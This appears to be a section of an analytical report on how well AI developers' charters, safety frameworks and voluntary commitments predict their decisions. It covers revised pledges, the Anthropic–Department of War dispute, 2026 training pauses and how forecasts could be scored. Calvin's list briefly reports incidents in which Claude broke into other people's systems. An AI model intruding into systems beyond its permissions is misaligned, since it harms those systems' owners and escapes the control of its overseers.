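In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a company blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

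The profit forecast was right about the direction of this change but not its timing. Someone who predicted every January from 2019 that Google would drop the pledge that year would have been wrong six times before being right in 2025. Trusting the pledge would have given the correct prediction in each year before 2025.

OpenAI made a smaller and more conditional change in April 2025. It added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's conduct therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. If an outsider sees a 30% chance that a rival will release such a model this year, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then use the clause, the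 chance that OpenAI will weaken its safeguards in this way is 15%.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines what the framework demands, requests and allows. According to the paper, the framework lets the chief executive release dangerous models on his own authority, especially if other developers have already done so, and requests but does not demand that the board's safety committee hold him to account. Separate agreements allow the committee to halt a release, so he has less freedom than this reading suggests.

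Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own. Under the old policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees either accepted the change or failed to prevent it. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted, about a week before the change, that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. This was a hint of trouble, but forecasters could not tell from it which way the company would go.

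Anthropic's mission was also not enough to predict whether the company would pause alone. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a developer raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the developer is among the leaders. People who accept this argument can believe that a decision not to pause alone protects the mission, while others will see it as surrendering to competition.

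All three companies gave public reasons for the changes. None broke a rule by amending it, but a forecaster who had relied on the old wording would still have been wrong.

### How often a written commitment survives

Three abandoned promises are a poor sample, because promises that stay unchanged rarely make the news. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses a better sample. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared the commitments in consecutive versions, covering twelve revisions in all. He classified each commitment in the older version as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section.

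Zhu mainly studied how openly developers announce these changes, but his counts also show how long commitments last. Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved about 43% of the commitments in the older versions. The table gives the figures for the five developers.

| Developer | Revisions compared | Commitments in the older versions | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
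| Anthropic | 2 | 142 | 103 (73%) |
| OpenAI | 1 | 41 | 30 (73%) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 72 | 23 (32%) |
| xAI | 4 | 175 | 43 (25%) |
| Meta | 1 | 49 | 11 (22%) |

The two developers with mission guardians changed their commitments the most, the opposite of what someone who trusted their structures would expect. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because Zhu left out five smaller revisions for which the company had published marked-up copies showing every edit. He checked one in full and found only five important changes in a document with 61 commitments. Adding that revision would bring Anthropic's share down to 53% at most.

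Developers that promise more also have more they can withdraw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, two months before it dropped the pause pledge, and the median was 18%. For the measures that reduce risk, Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38% and xAI 5%. A demanding policy may still require more after it is weakened than a weak policy that has not changed.

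A commitment that is a good guide to a release next month may be a poor guide to one in two years, after the developer has made one or two major revisions to its framework. A forecaster should therefore check how soon the developer is likely to revise it.

Outsiders also need to read the new text themselves. Zhu looked at 392 important changes that developers had accompanied with an explanation, such as a list of edits or a blog post. Developers did not mention 30% of these changes in the explanation, and for another 34% they named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

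Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly by whether AI made research progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It removed the example and the dates, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. When Anthropic loosened its unilateral commitments in February 2026, it explained why at length but did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed twelve changes in April 2025 but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access.

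Zhu does not accuse the companies of concealment, since the staff who write these explanations may be proudest of what they have added. His method is weakened by the fact that he designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and that the other coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on which commitments had become weaker but less well on whether a developer had announced the change.

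Even an unchanged framework may be too vague to support a forecast. Stelling and colleagues complain that vague commitments make company decisions difficult to predict, and point to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about pausing development. The frameworks did best on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They did much worse on how much risk the company would accept, with every developer scoring below 25%. Outsiders can often learn the steps that lead to a release decision but not how much weight the developer gives to harm, which decided the outcome in the worked example.

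### Promises to the White House

A company can leave the wording of a promise unchanged and still not do what it requires. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

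The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple came last with four, and xAI had not signed. The two developers with mission guardians again scored highest, but Anthropic satisfied only one more indicator than Google, an ordinary division of a listed company. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

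Scores varied more between commitments than between the leading developers. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Eleven scored nothing on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract but 22.9% according to its results section. This seems to fit a forecast based on profit, since companies kept the promises that also advertised their products. But half of the companies scored nothing on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company has good reason to publicise such rewards.

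A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have protected its weights well without disclosing how. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Half of the companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio even though they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also can't tell how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing anything. This matters to forecasters. If OpenAI would have done the same 25 things anyway, outsiders could still learn from its promise what it was already planning, but not whether it keeps a promise when doing so requires a sacrifice.

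### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War

Anthropic faced a much more expensive choice in February 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the company had a $200 million contract with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and had been the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. Anthropic's policy for military and intelligence customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but the Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

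On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Hegseth threatened either to invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep it out of military work. Anthropic refused on 26 February, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further than he had threatened, announcing that no company that does business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

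A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic wanted only profit would probably have expected it to accept. The contract was small for a company of its size, but a government campaign against the company could have frightened off other customers and suppliers. Another forecaster who made the same assumption, but counted the value of Anthropic's reputation with its staff and customers, might have expected it to refuse. Anthropic's mission did not make the decision easier to predict. The company wants AI to strengthen democracy, and its directors could have cited that goal either for helping the American military or for refusing to help it watch Americans.

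A forecaster who relied on Anthropic's published policy would have predicted its decision precisely. Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its restrictions, though its earlier loosening of terms for national security customers might have suggested it would give up those two as well. Anyone who expected Anthropic to avoid military work in general would have been wrong. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, credits Amodei for his stand but notes that the military was using Claude for targeting before the dispute and even after it, presumably with Anthropic's consent.

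OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department. The profit forecast would have been right, and OpenAI's mission was compatible with agreeing or refusing. Since the two companies have similar legal forms, an outsider would have made better predictions by comparing what their leaders had said about military AI and which uses each company's contracts excluded.

The government's response was harder to forecast than Anthropic's refusal, and courts have disagreed about whether that response was lawful. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about AI safety, and that Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company had no legal basis (National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different statute. The majority decided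 that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

If the ruling stands, developers will know that refusing the government, even in good faith, can lose them all their military business. Forecasters should then be less confident that Anthropic or any other developer would refuse next time.

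### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 after safety incidents involving their own models. OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed one of its Muse models, both over safety concerns. The companies could make all of these decisions without action by a foundation or a trust.

The mission forecast fits the decision to stop, since a developer that puts humanity's interests first ought to stop when its models behave dangerously. But a developer that cared only about profit might have stopped too, because carrying on after an incident risks lawsuits, stricter laws and the loss of nervous customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A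 short pause could be in a developer's financial interest if it makes such an order less likely.

Written policy was also a poor guide to Anthropic's pause, but this time the company did more than its policy required. In February it gave up its promise to pause some training, and only months later it did so anyway. A forecaster who took the February change to mean that Anthropic would never stop on its own would have been too pessimistic. The change made a pause optional, and the company still had reasons to choose one.

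The decisions are also weak evidence about the effect of legal form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have very different structures, but all three held something back in the same year. They had seen the same incidents, and the same regulators and customers were watching them.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law set off a public argument about the company's motives. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The only dangers that would count are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developer's control.

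Nathan Calvin of Encode responded in October by asking, in effect, what Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of nine things that seemed at odds with a company worried about the speed of AI development. Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, signed computing deals worth $500 billion, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and let Claude lead 26% of its development tasks. It had dropped the pause pledge and written a weaker compliance framework. In a letter that it later partly retracted, it had told Congress that incidents in which Claude broke into other people's systems were mostly caused by misconfiguration. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and drafted the bill.

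Amodei replied with a list of his own, of things that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer:

- It supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.
- It blocks so many questions about biology, to prevent weapons, that legitimate researchers complain and competitors advertise their looser rules.
- It had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, which he thinks cost it much of a lead of several months.
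- He argued in June that the government should be able to block model releases.
- It refused the Department of War's terms.
- It supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, although partners on whom it depends disagree.
- It won't sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries.
- It publishes long, detailed reports on the risks of its models.

He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill better. He considered the chips, the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business, and defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility. He also conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his own list.

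Two readers of the draft bill interpreted it very differently. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock, who called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker in key ways than a rival proposal from the summer. He pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had particular reason for distrust, since the government had spent much of the year trying to exclude it.

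Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company took the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from existing California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The bill would also let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz considers a big improvement. A company trying only to protect itself would have had little reason to include that provision, unless it hoped to make the rest of the bill easier to accept.

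Two well-informed people can read this record very differently depending on which examples they consider. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a company devoted to its mission is one and a half times as likely as a profit-seeking one to do each thing on Amodei's list, and that the items are independent. A reader who starts with even odds and sees only those eight items will be 96% sure that Anthropic is devoted to its mission. Now suppose that a profit-seeking company is one and a half times as likely to do each thing on Calvin's list. After the reader sees those nine items too, the figure drops to 40%. Both men chose their examples to support an argument, so the length of either list is weak evidence.

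Several of these items are weaker evidence for one reading over the other than they look. Holding back Mythos gave up sales, but Anthropic has been short of computing power and may not have been able to serve many more customers. A profit-seeking company would spend on chips, but so would a company that believed it had to lead in order to raise standards. The biology restrictions are better evidence for Amodei's reading, because they annoy customers every day and rivals gain from them. The weaker compliance framework is better evidence for Calvin's reading, because few customers would notice how Anthropic uses its models internally.

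The two lists are useful to a forecaster even if the question of motive remains unsettled. Most of Amodei's examples are decisions to refuse a customer, restrict a use or support a law, while most of Calvin's concern how fast Anthropic builds its next model. On this record, Anthropic often gives up revenue to prevent a specific harm but seldom gives up its place among the leading AI companies. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the company used its prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The training pause is a partial exception, and a long pause while rivals continued would show that the pattern was wrong.

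### What a fair test would need

The evidence in this section is not a proper test of whether structure helps outsiders predict decisions. The table at the start lists eight decisions by four companies, most of them included because they surprised people or made news. This selection favours the profit forecast, since developers usually abandon a promise when keeping it has become expensive. The forecast would do worse on a list that included every year in which Google kept its weapons pledge.

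Forecasters who already know the outcome can also easily adjust what they "would have" predicted. After Anthropic refused the Department of War, its reputation with customers seemed an obvious commercial reason to refuse. Had it accepted, the same forecaster could have cited the contract as the reason. Writing down a probability before the decision, as people do on forecasting platforms, is the only protection against this. Wang, Stelling, Zhu and their co-authors examined what companies had published or done, and none of them asked anyone to forecast a decision.

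Such forecasts are easy to score with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anthropic refused the Department, so a forecaster who gave that a 90% chance would have scored 0.01, and one who gave it 30% would have scored 0.49. Researchers could give one group of forecasters a developer's governance documents and another group only its commercial news, then compare the groups' average scores over many decisions.

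Testing whether governance documents improve forecasts would take many decisions. Suppose the documents raised the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts from 60% to 70%, a considerable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 360 independent forecasts made with the documents and as many made without them. Five developers do not make that many important governance decisions in several years, and asking a hundred people about the same decision does not help much, because they will tend to be right or wrong together.

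Researchers could get more data by including routine decisions, such as whether a developer will release a model by a certain date, publish a promised report on time or change its safety framework within six months. They would have to list the questions in advance and keep those where nothing happened. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of a company's structure from those of the people who run it. OpenAI has had only one long-serving chief executive, Sam Altman, since it began taking investors' money, and Anthropic's only chief executive has been Dario Amodei. Until one of them leaves and the structure stays, outsiders cannot tell how much of either company's conduct comes from its charter and how much from its chief executive.
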